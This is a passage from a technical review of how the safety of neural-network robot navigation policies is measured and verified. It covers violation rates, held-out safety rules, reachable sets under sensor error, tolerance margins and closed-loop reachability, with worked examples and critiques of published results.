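The share of replaced actions ranks the five policies in nearly the same order as the collision figures, with only two pairs of neighbours swapped. With so few policies, though, agreement this close would occur by chance about once in 15 times. The time spent in possibly unsafe regions is almost unrelated to the collision figures. Unlike a violation rate, the share of replaced actions counts only unsafe choices in situations that the robot meets.

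Large differences in violation rate sometimes go with differences in collisions, but the studies so far are too small to show how reliable the link is. A better test would measure the violation rates of many policies and count each policy's collisions over thousands of runs in the same rooms. A collection like the 780 TurtleBot policies would be large enough. A more direct approach is to test a policy in simulation on the unsafe inputs that a verifier has found. *Analyzing Adversarial Inputs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* does this with a measure called the adversarial collision rate.

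### Training a policy to lower its violation rate

If a violation rate measures something useful, it's natural to train policies to reduce it. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning by Verifying Task-Level Properties* does this by changing the reward:

adjusted reward = reward − estimated violation rate

The penalty applies when the robot's current readings fall within a safety rule's input set. The program estimates the violation rate on that set from random inputs. Because the penalty covers many situations around the current one, the robot can learn from it without crashing first, whereas an ordinary collision penalty gives no signal until the robot hits something.

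The estimate is quick enough to use during training. For ten partly trained policies and three rules, sampling 100 random inputs per rule gave an average violation rate of 76.0%, while the formal tool ProVe gave 76.5%. Sampling took about 0.05 seconds, and ProVe took more than two and a half minutes.

The researchers trained a TurtleBot 3 with 11 lidar beams, using rules against driving or turning towards a close obstacle. They compared the violation penalty with plain PPO, a collision penalty and LPPO, with ten runs of each. The table shows the results in a new room. It also gives formal violation figures, summed over the three rules, for policies trained among moving obstacles. The cost per goal is the collision cost divided by the number of goals.

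| Training method | Goals reached | Collision cost | Cost per goal | Formal violation, three rules added up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 10.0 | 52.0 | 5.2 | 1.00 |
| Collision penalty | 6.4 | 25.5 | 4.0 | 0.44 |
| LPPO | 2.5 | 18.2 | 7.3 | 0.37 |
| Violation penalty | 7.7 | 17.9 | 2.3 | 0.31 |

Here the formal figures rank the methods in the same order as collision cost does, although the researchers had trained one method to lower this measure. The violation penalty also gave the lowest cost per goal, but plain PPO reached more goals. For policies trained among fixed obstacles, the formal figures were much closer together, from 1.11 to 1.24, so they would have been little help in predicting the large differences in collision cost.

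The CROP experiment used a similar penalty with hand-written rules and got the opposite result, with low violation of those rules but many collisions. This may be because the program in the task-level study also wrote a new rule whenever the robot got into an unsafe situation, while the CROP team's comparison method relied only on its five fixed rules. When the task-level researchers removed the automatic rules, an average of less than one remaining rule applied to each unsafe situation, so the robot got no violation penalty in some of them. The two studies also used different robot sensors and rooms, so this explanation remains a guess.

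Retraining can also improve the average without improving the worst case. In *ROVER*, people acting as regulators reviewed how well a navigation policy followed written rules and asked for improvements. After more training, compliance with a rule against sharp turns rose by 53%, but the score of the worst violation stayed at −0.03. *ROVER* tested the new policy on the same rules that had prompted the retraining, so the increase doesn't show whether the policy became safer in other ways.

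### Rules left out of training

The clearest test of whether safety training carries over to other rules involves a surgical robot. Pore, Corsi and colleagues (*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Formal Verification for Tissue Retraction*, 2021) simulated a robot arm that grasps the fat covering a kidney and lifts it to expose a tumour. The tool must stay inside a safe workspace, away from the spine, ribs and other hard structures. Eleven rules limit this workspace in different directions, some for the approach to the tumour and others for the lifting.

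The team trained one policy without any safety penalty and three others with a penalty for breaking some of the rules. The penalty depended on what the tool did during training. After training, the team calculated violation rates on all eleven rules. The averages below are calculated from the team's results for each rule.

| Policy | Rules used in training | Average violation on those rules | Same rules, policy without penalty | Average violation on the other rules | Same rules, policy without penalty |
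|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy 4 | 3 | 0.0% | 33.0% | 20.0% | 24.8% |
| Policy 5 | 3 | 4.8% | 37.3% | 25.2% | 23.2% |
| Policy 6 | 5 | 0.3% | 17.3% | 27.7% | 35.2% |

On the rules used in training, the three policies had violation rates of 0%, except for two rates of 14.3% and 1.6%. On the remaining rules, their violation rates were about as high as those of the policy without safety training. An engineer who checked policy 4 only on its three training rules would have found no violations, even though the policy broke one of the other rules on every input.

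Some violation rates rose. Policy 5 broke a limit on sideways movement during lifting on 100% of inputs, compared with 11.3% for the policy without a penalty. Pore and colleagues suggest that a policy may compensate for one set of limits by breaking others. For example, a tool that learns to stay away from one side of the workspace might drift too far towards the opposite side. They say this needs more investigation. The results also come from only one policy for each set of training rules.

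Navigation policies could fail in the same way. A robot that learns not to turn towards obstacles on its left might turn right too readily, and checking only the rule about left turns would miss this. Teams that train policies to follow safety rules should therefore keep some rules out of training and report the violation rates on those rules separately, as machine-learning researchers test a network on data it hasn't seen.

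If a training rule covers obstacles up to 18 cm ahead, a held-out rule for 19 cm would test almost nothing new, while a rule about obstacles behind the robot would cover a different danger. Some rules are too easy to be informative. Two of the eleven surgical rules had a violation rate of 0% for every policy, including the one without safety training. Comparing each result with that of a policy without safety training, as in the table above, makes such rules easy to spot.

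If a team wants its final policy to learn from every rule it has, it can first train several policies, each with a different group of rules left out, to see whether the training method carries over to the missing rules. Pore and colleagues did something close to this with their three groups. The team then needs new rules to test the final policy. It could get them from collisions in rooms it didn't use for training, using CROP's way of turning a collision into a rule. If the team uses those rules to choose between policies or adjust the training, it will need another new set for the final result.

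It also helps to report each rule's violation rate alongside the average. The surgical policy trained on all eleven rules had an average violation rate of 3.1%, but it broke the limit on the side of the spine on 24.4% of inputs.

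## How safe are a policy's actions when its sensors are slightly wrong?

A violation rate covers a large box of sensor readings, many of which the robot may never encounter. Another approach takes readings from the robot's past journeys and calculates all the actions the policy could choose if each reading were slightly off. This set of actions is called the *action reachable set*.

Each reading gets an error band of size ε:

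received reading = true reading + ε × z, where z can be anything from −1 to 1

If an obstacle is 0.40 m away and ε is 0.01 m, the policy may receive any distance from 0.39 to 0.41 m. Each reading has its own error z, so the possible inputs form a small box around the true ones. The reachable set might then be every combination of a speed from 0.30 to 0.32 m/s and a turning rate from −0.05 to 0.05 rad/s. In practice, a program calculates a slightly larger set that is certain to contain every possible action.

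### Following an error through one neuron

Interval propagation can produce such a set, but its ranges are often far too wide because it ignores that several units depend on the same reading. A *Taylor model* preserves these shared dependencies by describing a unit's output as a polynomial in the sensor errors z, plus a small range, called the remainder, that covers whatever the polynomial misses.

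The program handles weighted sums easily by adding the polynomials and the remainders separately. ReLU is harder because no polynomial can exactly match the kink in its graph at zero. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) replaces ReLU with a Bernstein polynomial, a smooth curve calculated from a function's values at evenly spaced points.

Suppose a unit computes ReLU(10d − 3.98) from the front distance d. With a true distance of 0.40 m and a band of 0.01 m, the input to the ReLU is 0.02 + 0.1z, which ranges from −0.08 to 0.12. For a second-order curve, the program evaluates the ReLU at the two ends and the midpoint of this range. The results are 0, 0.02 and 0.12. It then blends them, with t rising from 0 at the lower end to 1 at the upper end:

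curve = 0 × (1 − t)² + 0.02 × 2t(1 − t) + 0.12 × t²

Since t = (1 + z)/2, this simplifies to 0.04 + 0.06z + 0.02z².

The curve never dips below the ReLU, and Huang and colleagues prove that the gap between them is widest at the kink. There the curve is at 0.0288 and the ReLU at zero. Lowering the whole curve by half that gap leaves an error of at most 0.0144 in either direction:

unit's output = 0.0256 + 0.06z + 0.02z² ± 0.0144

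For this unit alone, the Taylor model is worse than interval propagation. It allows outputs from −0.029 to 0.12, while interval propagation gives the exact range, 0 to 0.12. The benefit appears in the next layer. Suppose a second unit outputs 6d − 2.3, which equals 0.1 + 0.06z, and the policy sets its speed to 0.2 m/s plus the first unit's output minus the second's. The two 0.06z terms cancel:

speed = 0.1256 + 0.02z² ± 0.0144

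| Method | Possible speeds |
|---|---|
| Exact answer | 0.112 to 0.160 m/s |
| Taylor model | 0.111 to 0.160 m/s |
| Interval propagation | 0.040 to 0.280 m/s |

Remainders still build up from layer to layer. POLAR slows the buildup by carrying each remainder through the later weighted sums as a formula, instead of enclosing it in a new box each time. In one test with a simulated drone, this made the final remainder one-eighth as wide.

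Dong, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Reachability Verification Based Reliability Assessment for Deep Reinforcement Learning Controlled Robotics*, made the method faster for ReLU networks. Their program uses a Bernstein polynomial only when a ReLU's input range includes zero, since the ReLU is otherwise exactly linear. This cut the average computing time from 128.5 to 6.7 seconds and tightened the bounds. With the original version, errors accumulated so quickly that almost every starting area for the team's underwater robot looked unsafe.

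### How VIA trains and scores a policy

He and colleagues use this faster version in VIA. This method trains a navigation policy to limit its CVaR, the average cost of its worst runs, and then checks the policy's reachable sets. They simulated a TurtleBot 3 in a 10 m square arena with eight cylindrical obstacles, four in fixed positions and four in random ones. As before, each step within the danger distance costs 1.

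The robot's state consists of 25 numbers, which describe 20 lidar distances, the distance and angle to the goal, and the robot's previous action. VIA adds a 26th, the remaining *cost budget*. CVaR depends on the cost of a whole run, so the same position can call for different behaviour depending on how much cost the robot has already built up. The budget starts at the program's estimate of the value at risk, the cost that 90% of runs should stay below. After each step, the program updates it:

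new budget = (old budget − cost of the step) / 0.99

The 0.99 is the discount factor, which gives later costs slightly less weight. A second network predicts a spread of possible future costs. The program averages the predictions that are at or above the remaining budget and penalises the policy for them. After each round of 70 runs, it raises its estimate of the value at risk if more than a tenth of the runs had costs at or above the current estimate, and lowers it if fewer did.

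Once training is over, the team goes through recorded runs and checks each state in three steps:

1. POLAR places a band of 0.01 around the readings and calculates the lowest and highest speed and turning rate that the policy could choose. The cost budget stays at its starting value.
2. The program takes the lowest, middle and highest value of each, which makes nine combinations.
3. It simulates the robot's motion under each combination until the next decision. The state passes if the robot stays more than 0.4 m from every obstacle in all nine cases.

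The score is the share of states that pass:

reachability safety rate = states that pass / states checked

The band of 0.01 is small. He and colleagues chose it to match the noise that their training method adds to actions, rather than basing it on lidar measurements. They give no unit, but if the inputs are in metres, it means an error of 1 cm. *Robust Global-Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (2026) tests a robot with random lidar errors with a standard deviation of 5 cm. It also delays the scans by 200 milliseconds, drops 30% of them and adds false close readings. Turnquist (2025) points out in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* that sensing errors vary considerably with the system's state, so a single fixed band is also a simplification.

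Because the band is so small, VIA's reachable sets are narrow, spanning on average 0.019 m/s in speed and 0.087 rad/s in turning rate. At ten decisions a second, the nine simulated motions would differ by about 2 mm in distance travelled and half a degree in direction. The result for a VIA state therefore depends mostly on how close the robot already is to an obstacle and where it is heading, and much less on the sensor error.

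### Does the rate reveal risks that average cost hides?

He et al. compared VIA with six other training methods, using the same basic network design for all of them. TD3 and TD7 have no safety constraint. SAC-Lagrangian and RCPO limit the average cost per run, while WCSAC and CVaR-CPO limit the CVaR of that cost, as VIA does. They trained each method with five seeds and tested it on ten fixed start-goal pairs. The last three columns give the reachability safety rate over successful runs, over runs that ended in a collision, and over all checked states.

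| Method | Success | Collision | Average cost | Rate, successful runs | Rate, colliding runs | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 | 76.7% | 15.0% | not given | 98.9% | 85.2% | 98.4% |
| TD7 | 78.0% | 12.0% | not given | 97.3% | 84.7% | 95.1% |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 64.0% | 36.0% | 3.52 | 97.4% | 86.4% | 94.3% |
| RCPO | 90.0% | 4.0% | 1.17 | 98.5% | 91.7% | 97.4% |
| WCSAC | 88.0% | 12.0% | 1.79 | 97.5% | 88.1% | 95.6% |
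| CVaR-CPO | 76.0% | 24.0% | 3.22 | 96.5% | 87.2% | 94.1% |
| VIA | 98.3% | 1.7% | 1.52 | 99.6% | 94.4% | 99.1% |

The team's main finding is that average cost and the reachability safety rate can rank policies differently. RCPO had the lowest average cost, but its overall safety rate was 97.4%, compared with 99.1% for VIA. He and colleagues conclude that reachability analysis identifies risks that average cost does not reflect.

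The table gives only modest support for this. RCPO and VIA differ too little in cost to be ranked by it, and VIA's lower collision rate was already a reason to prefer it. The five methods with a cost figure rank nearly the same by cost as by collision rate. Besides RCPO and VIA, only SAC-Lagrangian and CVaR-CPO swap places, and their overall rates differ by just 0.2 percentage points.

TD3 is a bigger problem for the overall rate. It has no safety constraint and collided in 15% of runs, compared with 4% for RCPO, yet its overall rate was 98.4%, one percentage point higher than RCPO's. TD3 also collided almost nine times as often as VIA, but its overall rate was only 0.7 points lower.

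Run length probably explains much of this. The overall rate gives every state equal weight, and a run that ends early in a crash contributes few states. Judging by TD3's three rates, its colliding runs supplied only about 4% of its checked states. A run that times out lasts 300 steps and can contribute far more states. RCPO timed out in 6% of its runs. If the robot spent that time close to obstacles, those runs would have lowered RCPO's rate more than its crashes did.

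The same problem shows up when comparing versions of VIA trained with three values of α. A higher α makes training focus on a smaller and more extreme group of bad runs. The team also ran the α = 0.9 policy on a real Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled outdoor robot, in 500 trials in a laboratory laid out like the simulation.

| VIA policy | Collision | Rate, successful runs | Rate, colliding runs | Overall rate |
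|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 0.1, simulated | 12.0% | 99.5% | 87.3% | 98.7% |
| α = 0.5, simulated | 10.0% | 99.6% | 92.1% | 97.6% |
| α = 0.9, simulated | 1.7% | 99.6% | 94.4% | 99.1% |
| α = 0.9, real robot | 8.0% | 99.9% | 91.0% | 99.2% |

He and colleagues write that safety improves consistently as α increases, but the overall rate fell from 98.7% to 97.6% before it rose, even though every other figure in the table improved between α = 0.1 and α = 0.5. To produce the overall rate reported at α = 0.5, colliding runs would have had to supply about 27% of the checked states, though only 10% of runs collided. Either those runs were more than three times as long as the successful ones, or the team calculated the collision rate from a different mix of runs.

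*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) found that risk-averse training generally raises the performance a policy is guaranteed to keep when its observations are wrong. But more risk aversion didn't always raise that guarantee further.

On the real robot, collisions rose from 1.7% to 8.0% of runs while the overall rate stayed at about 99%. The rate may therefore have missed a nearly fivefold increase in crashes, though the team takes its steadiness as evidence that the policy keeps its safety margin in the real world. The team attributes the lower success rate to sensor noise and delays in carrying out commands, among other difficulties. The check doesn't model delays, and it covers sensor errors only up to 0.01.

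### How many unsafe states are there in a journey?

Even runs that ended in a collision scored between 84.7% and 94.4%, because most of their states came well before the crash. Judging by how long the team's checks took, an average run has about 91 states. If a run of that length ends in a crash and only its last state fails the check, it scores 98.9%, which is higher than RCPO's overall rate.

Multiplying the share of failed states by the length of a journey makes the rates easier to interpret:

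unsafe states per journey = (1 − reachability safety rate) × states per journey

At 91 states per journey, VIA's 99.1% means 0.8 unsafe states and RCPO's 97.4% means 2.4, so a gap of 1.7 percentage points is almost a threefold difference in unsafe states. Neither figure is very reassuring, because a single unsafe state can be enough for a collision.

The average also doesn't show how the unsafe states are distributed across journeys. If they occurred independently, about 44% of VIA's journeys and 9% of RCPO's would have none. But they probably come in clusters, since a robot that is too close to an obstacle at one step is usually still close at the next. RCPO's average of 2.4 could come from short unsafe stretches on most journeys or long ones on a few. Reporting the share of journeys with at least one unsafe state would help distinguish these cases and keep long unsafe stretches from dominating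 the result.

Like clearance, the rate also depends on where each policy happened to drive, so it needs a success rate beside it.

### What the check proves, and what it costs

He and colleagues state that they prove only the bounds on the actions. The collision check that follows tests nine samples at each time step and doesn't prove that the robot will drive safely.

The test can pass an unsafe state, because an action between the nine samples might hit something that all nine avoid, although this is unlikely when the reachable set is so narrow. It can also fail a safe state, because the program combines the highest speed with the sharpest turn even if the network never chooses them together. The test requires a map of the obstacles and assumes that the robot carries out each command exactly.

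In their survey, Marzari and colleagues warn that a policy can be robust at every step and still become unsafe as small errors build up over a long run.

Checking one state took an average of 2.5 seconds with ten parallel threads, or about 3.8 minutes per journey. At that rate, fifty journeys would take a little over three hours. To keep the analysis manageable, the team limited the network's hidden layers to 26 units, which they list as a limitation of the method.

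Newer tools are much faster. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) is a tutorial on using α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 verifier competition, for control problems. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) used α,β-CROWN to bound a simulated rover's actions on a grid of 100 million combinations of position, heading and time. This took about 30 minutes, or roughly 55,000 combinations per second. The speed isn't directly comparable with VIA's because the rover's network takes estimated position and heading instead of lidar readings, but the gap is very large.

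### The largest error a policy tolerates

VIA fixes the sensor error and counts the states that pass. One can instead increase the error until the policy fails, which gives a safety margin in the sensor's units. When the side is clear, the safe version of the two-beam policy from the earlier sections turns away from an obstacle if its front reading is below 0.25 m. It therefore tolerates errors smaller than 10 cm at a true front distance of 0.15 m, and smaller than 5 cm at 0.20 m.

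For a larger network, a search can find an error that makes the policy fail, which shows that the policy's tolerance is below the size of that error. *Tolerance of Reinforcement Learning Controllers against Deviations in Cyber Physical Systems* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) searches simulations for small deviations that make a controller break a rule written in signal temporal logic. Tests with random noise give similar but rougher information. The navigation system in *Learning to Navigate with Minimal Parameters* (2026) fails when random errors in its depth camera have a standard deviation of 0.05 times the distance squared. If distances are in metres, that is 5 cm at one metre and 20 cm at two.

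A proof instead establishes an amount of error that the policy is guaranteed to tolerate. Lin and colleagues did this for a simulated aircraft that taxis along a runway at 5 m/s, using a neural network to estimate its position from camera images. They measured the network's errors on test images and chose error bands wide enough to cover a given share of them. If the errors stay within a band that covers 99.68% of those observed, an aircraft that starts on the centre line provably stays on the runway for 20 seconds. With a slightly wider band, covering 99.7%, the original controller is no longer safe, but others with different settings are. This margin is easier to interpret than VIA's 0.01 because it is based on errors that the sensing system made.

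Lin and colleagues calculate how long a rover can safely drive in the dark before it must turn on its headlights. While the lights are off, the error in its estimated position can grow by 0.1 m every second. Turning them on resets the error to zero. A neural network trained to imitate a conventional planner had to turn the lights on slightly earlier than the planner did, though part of that difference may come from loose bounds on the network's actions.

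Policies that look equally good in normal conditions can differ in tolerance. The robot-arm policies with narrow and wide clearance in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* did, even though they showed no significant difference in safe success at the pillar size used in training.

The policy that performs best with accurate sensors can be the least tolerant of sensor errors. *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets* (Chen, Liu and Katz, 2026) compared four training methods on a simulated running robot. Without sensor errors, plain PPO earned the highest discounted reward, 421.5, while a version trained to resist errors earned 349.4. When an attacker could shift every reading by up to 0.2, PPO's reward fell to 22.3, while the other policy's fell only to 337.8.

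The same error can matter much more in one sensor than in another. In a test with a one-legged hopping robot, Chen and colleagues added a constant 0.4 to one reading at a time. Adding it to the torso's angle barely changed the total reward (about 3,580, compared with the normal 3,548), but adding it to the torso's rotation speed cut the reward to 415. A single band for all inputs, like VIA's, could therefore be trivial for one reading and severe for another.

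The PD-NUUS method calculates a separate band of allowed error for each sensor reading in each state. The user chooses how much reward the policy may lose, and the program makes the bands as wide as it estimates that loss allows. The largest observed loss stayed within the chosen limit in 77% of 48 tests. The limit applies to reward, so using the method to measure safety would require a reward or cost that reflects collisions.

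Real disturbances often affect many readings together. Fog, for example, changes a whole camera image, and letting every pixel vary independently would include images that no camera could produce. *Testing Between the Test Cases* (Ghalan, Rodgers and Asher, 2026) instead blends a clear image with a foggy one from the same position, so that a single number sets the strength of the fog. With only that number unknown, a verifier can bound the steering of networks with up to about 100,000 ReLUs. It covered 133 positions along a simulated road in minutes.

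To decide how much steering error is acceptable, they calculate how far it would push the car sideways:

sideways drift = speed² × time² × steering error / (2 × wheelbase)

The car has 0.67 m to spare on each side of its lane. At 20 mph, it can stay in its lane despite a steering error of about 0.84° lasting just under two seconds. The team chose that duration to match the car's behaviour on a simulated highway, so the steering limit does not come from physics alone.

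Their results also show that a policy's steering error can be largest at an intermediate strength of disturbance. A policy that passes in clear weather and in full fog may therefore still fail in lighter fog, so a figure for how much disturbance it tolerates is meaningful only if it also passes at every lower strength.

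## How can safety be measured over a whole journey?

Suppose a robot drives down a dead-end corridor at 1.5 m/s. It can slow down by at most 1 m/s each second, so it needs 1.5² / (2 × 1) = 1.125 m to stop. If the end wall is 1 m away, the robot will hit it even if it brakes immediately. But the robot covers only about 15 cm in the next tenth of a second, so a check on that step alone finds no collision, whatever the policy does.

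Closed-loop verification can detect this kind of failure because it follows the policy and the robot's motion together over many steps. It needs a motion model that gives the robot's next position and speed for every action. It also needs a map, or a description of a class of environments such as hallways with right-angle turns, from which a program can calculate the lidar readings at any position.

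The program begins with a set of starting positions. It computes a set containing all the readings the robot might receive there, then a set containing all the actions the policy might choose, and then a set containing all the positions those actions could lead to. This last set becomes the starting set for the next step. Researchers call the resulting chain of position sets a reachable tube. If no part of the tube touches an obstacle, every journey from the original starting set is safe for the number of steps computed.

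### How the error grows from step to step

Each set must contain every position the robot could reach, so the program makes it slightly too large, and the next step starts from the enlarged set. Take a robot that drives beside a wall and tries to stay 0.5 m from it. At each step, the policy corrects half of the difference:

sideways movement = 0.5 × (0.5 − distance)

next distance = distance + sideways movement

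The robot starts between 56 and 64 cm from the wall. The program uses interval propagation: it first finds that the movement lies between −7 and −3 cm, then adds this range to the starting distance to get 49 to 61 cm. The true range is 53 to 57 cm. The computed range is too wide because the program combines the largest correction with the smallest distance, although the policy makes its largest correction when the distance is largest.

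| Step | True distances | Calculated enclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56 to 64 cm | 56 to 64 cm |
| 1 | 53 to 57 cm | 49 to 61 cm |
| 2 | 51.5 to 53.5 cm | 43.5 to 61.5 cm |
| 3 | 50.8 to 51.8 cm | 37.8 to 64.8 cm |
| 4 | 50.4 to 50.9 cm | 30.4 to 70.9 cm |
| 5 | 50.2 to 50.4 cm | 19.9 to 80.7 cm |

The true range halves at every step, while the enclosure grows by 50%. If a distance of 30 cm counts as a collision, the program can prove safety for four steps but not for five, even though the robot never comes closer than 50 cm.

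The Taylor models from the last section would avoid this error by keeping the formula for the distance. Another error, the wrapping effect, appears when the program encloses several quantities at once. Suppose the possible positions form a square, and the motion turns it by 45°. The smallest upright box around the turned square has twice the square's area. If the program keeps only the box, the area can double again at the next step.

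Lin and colleagues measured this growth for a simulated rover driving at 1 m/s with a round obstacle of 1 m radius in its way. The rover's estimated position could be wrong by 0.5 m in each direction. Two programs worked backwards from the obstacle to find every combination of position and heading from which the rover might hit it. NNV 2.0 tracks boxes of possible states from step to step, while the team's own program, RoVer-CoRe, calculates a value at each point of a grid. The table gives the volume of the possibly unsafe set, in square metres times radians.

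| Time allowed | RoVer-CoRe | NNV 2.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

NNV's last figure is larger than the rover's speed allows. In 2.5 seconds the rover travels at most 2.5 m, so it can hit the obstacle only if it starts within 3.5 m of its centre. The set of all positions and headings in that circle has a volume of about 242. At least a third of NNV's set therefore lies too far away for the rover to reach the obstacle in time.

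### The set of safe starting positions

Closed-loop verification can give a graded result, such as the share of a room from which the policy provably never collides. In *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018) calculated the set of these safe starting positions for a simulated lidar robot among straight-sided obstacles. The robot keeps a fixed heading, as a drone can, and moves according to a linear formula.

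Their program cuts the room into regions in which each laser beam always hits the same wall. Within a region, the processed readings depend linearly on the robot's position, so a solver can analyse the sensor, the network and the motion together. For each pair of regions, it checks whether the robot could move from the first to the second in one step. The program then marks every region that can lead to an obstacle as unsafe, and keeps marking regions that can lead to an unsafe one until it finds no more.

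Suppose a room has four regions. Region 1 leads only to region 2, and region 2 leads only back to itself. Region 3 can lead to region 2 or 4, and region 4 leads to an obstacle, so regions 3 and 4 are unsafe. If regions 1 and 2 cover half the floor, the policy has a proved-safe share of 50%.

Sun and colleagues prove that a robot starting in any of the remaining regions won't collide, however long it drives. But they note that the method isn't guaranteed to find the largest safe set. For example, region 3 counts as unsafe even if the robot can reach region 4 from only one corner of region 3.

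Computing time is the main obstacle. For 298 laser beams and obstacles with 12 corners, the program produced 142,487 regions in 87 seconds. For a network with two hidden layers of 40 units, finding the possible combinations of active and inactive ReLUs took 54 to 216 seconds for a single region. At that rate, processing all the regions would take months. The time depends on the network's depth as well as its size. This step took 43 seconds for a network with about 100 units in one layer, and 293 seconds with the same number in two layers.

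Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues (2026) class this as an abstraction method in their survey, *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification*, because it replaces continuous motion with a finite set of regions. Abstraction supports the widest range of rules, including "keep returning to both offices", but the number of regions can grow very quickly. Reachability methods, which calculate tubes, mainly handle rules of the form "reach this area and avoid that one". Certificate functions, described below, handle an even narrower range, such as staying inside a safe area. According to the survey, abstraction has received less attention than the other two because it scales badly.

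### How many steps can be proved safe?

Another graded result is the number of steps before the tube first touches an obstacle, which was four in the wall example. This number can be small for real networks, so researchers often fix the journey's length and ask how finely they must divide the starting set to complete the proof.

Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, did this for a one-tenth-scale racing car that steers through hallways using only lidar. The car drives at constant throttle, reaching about 2.4 m/s, and its network chooses a steering angle ten times a second. It can start anywhere in a 20 cm range across the middle of the hallway. To satisfy the property, the car must stay at least 0.3 m from the walls for seven seconds (70 decisions), which include one right-angle turn.

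The enclosures grew too quickly for one proof to cover the whole starting range, so the team cut the range into 40 pieces, each 0.5 cm wide, and checked each one separately. If this failed, they tried pieces 0.2 cm wide and then 0.1 cm wide.

They trained twelve controllers with 21 lidar rays, half with the DDPG algorithm and half with its successor, TD3. Their tool, Verisig, proved the property for ten of them, including all six trained with TD3. With 41 rays, it finished 98 of 100 pieces for one controller and failed on a larger one. With 61 rays, still far fewer than the 1,081 on the car's real lidar, it failed on both controllers.

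For the 21-ray controllers that were proved safe, checking a single piece took between 1.1 and 6.4 hours on average. The network accounted for at most a fifth of this time. Most of the rest was spent modelling the car and its lidar, because when the car's position is uncertain, a ray may hit either of two walls, and the program has to follow both possibilities.

Ivanov and colleagues interpret the size of the pieces as a measure of robustness, since a controller that needs smaller pieces is more sensitive to where it starts. They then drove the real car ten times with each 21-ray controller in each of two settings. In one, they covered most of the shiny surfaces, which can deflect a laser beam so that a wall looks like open space. In the other, they left the hallway as it was. Grouping their results by the outcome of the proof gives this table:

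| Outcome of the proof | Controllers | Safe runs, surfaces covered | Safe runs, ordinary hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved with 0.5 cm pieces | 7 | 64 of 70 (91%) | 52 of 70 (74%) |
| Proved with 0.2 cm pieces | 3 | 26 of 30 (87%) | 12 of 30 (40%) |
| Not proved | 2 | 19 of 20 (95%) | 8 of 20 (40%) |

The team concludes that verification is strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the hallway resembles the model. The high success rates suggest that the model was fairly accurate there, but the two controllers without a proof drove just as safely as the others.

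In the ordinary hallway, the seven controllers that passed with the largest pieces did much better. However, six of them were trained with TD3, and the only one trained with DDPG was safe in 2 of 10 runs. The training algorithm may therefore explain most of the difference, rather than piece size.

The ten proved controllers crashed in 36 of their 100 runs in the ordinary hallway. The proofs assumed that every ray returned the correct distance, so the crashes don't contradict them. When the team removed five rays near the turn in simulation, four of the controllers stayed safe in 24%, 51%, 75% and 83% of runs. On the real car, the same four were safe in 0, 4, 9 and 9 of their ten runs.

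The number of proved steps can also be a training target. In *Verified Safe Reinforcement Learning for Neural Network Dynamic Models*, Wu, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2024) train a controller until a verifier can prove one step safe, then two, and so on. They train more on starting regions where the proof fails or nearly fails, and if one controller can't cover every start, they train several. On driving and drone tasks, they proved safety for up to ten times as many steps as earlier methods. Their controllers also stayed safe in every test, even far beyond the proved number of steps, so that number understates how long they can operate safely.

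Long journeys can also be divided into shorter ones. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) treats each segment of a racing track as a separate scenario of 30 steps. If the position estimates are accurate, the controller ends each segment with the heading it needs to start the next, so it can safely drive any sequence of segments.

### The smallest distance in the worst case

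A tube that misses every obstacle by a millimetre passes the same test as one that misses by a metre. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, named after the type of equation it solves, gives a result in metres:

value of a start = smallest distance to an obstacle during the journey, under the worst allowed errors

A value of 0.2 m means that no allowed sequence of errors can bring the robot closer than 20 cm to an obstacle. Distances inside an obstacle are negative, so a value of zero or less means that some allowed sequence causes a collision. This value is the lowest signal temporal logic score for "always stay clear of obstacles" across all allowed errors, rather than the score for one recorded run.

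The program calculates the values backwards from the end of the journey. With no time left, the value is the current distance. Before that, in a version with separate steps:

value now = smaller of (distance now, lowest value among the possible next positions)

Suppose the robot is 0.5 m from an obstacle, and its next position has a value of 0.3 m or −0.1 m, depending on the sensor error. Its current position has a value of −0.1 m, which means a bad enough error leads to a collision.

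The standard calculation assumes the best possible control at every moment, so it measures what the robot could achieve. Lin and colleagues keep the policy fixed, so the value measures that policy. They used this method to compare controllers for a taxiing aircraft, all starting from the same point. A controller that reacted too strongly to sideways position overcorrected when the position estimate was wrong, and steered the aircraft off the runway. One that reacted too strongly to heading let the aircraft drift off while it seemed correctly aligned.

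They also compared the values with random simulation, using a conventional planner for their rover. From every point on a grid, they simulated 10,000 journeys with random errors and recorded the worst result. The simulations missed many of the unsafe starting points. The estimates had stabilised after a tenth of the runs, so more runs would have helped little. Some collisions probably require errors that keep pushing the rover in the same direction, which random errors rarely do.

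A grid becomes impractical as the number of quantities grows. With 100 points for each quantity, a rover described by two position coordinates and a heading needs a million points, while a drone described by twelve quantities needs 10²⁴. Researchers therefore train networks to estimate the value. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) describes a network for a racing car with a top speed of 10 m/s, trained on 20 tracks and evaluated on three others. The researchers gave the network an overhead view of the track because a lidar can't sense what lies beyond a sharp turn. On a real car, they used it to correct a poorly tuned controller. Without the correction, the controller had collided three times in its first lap. Such estimates can be useful, but they don't prove that a policy is safe.

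### Proofs with no time limit

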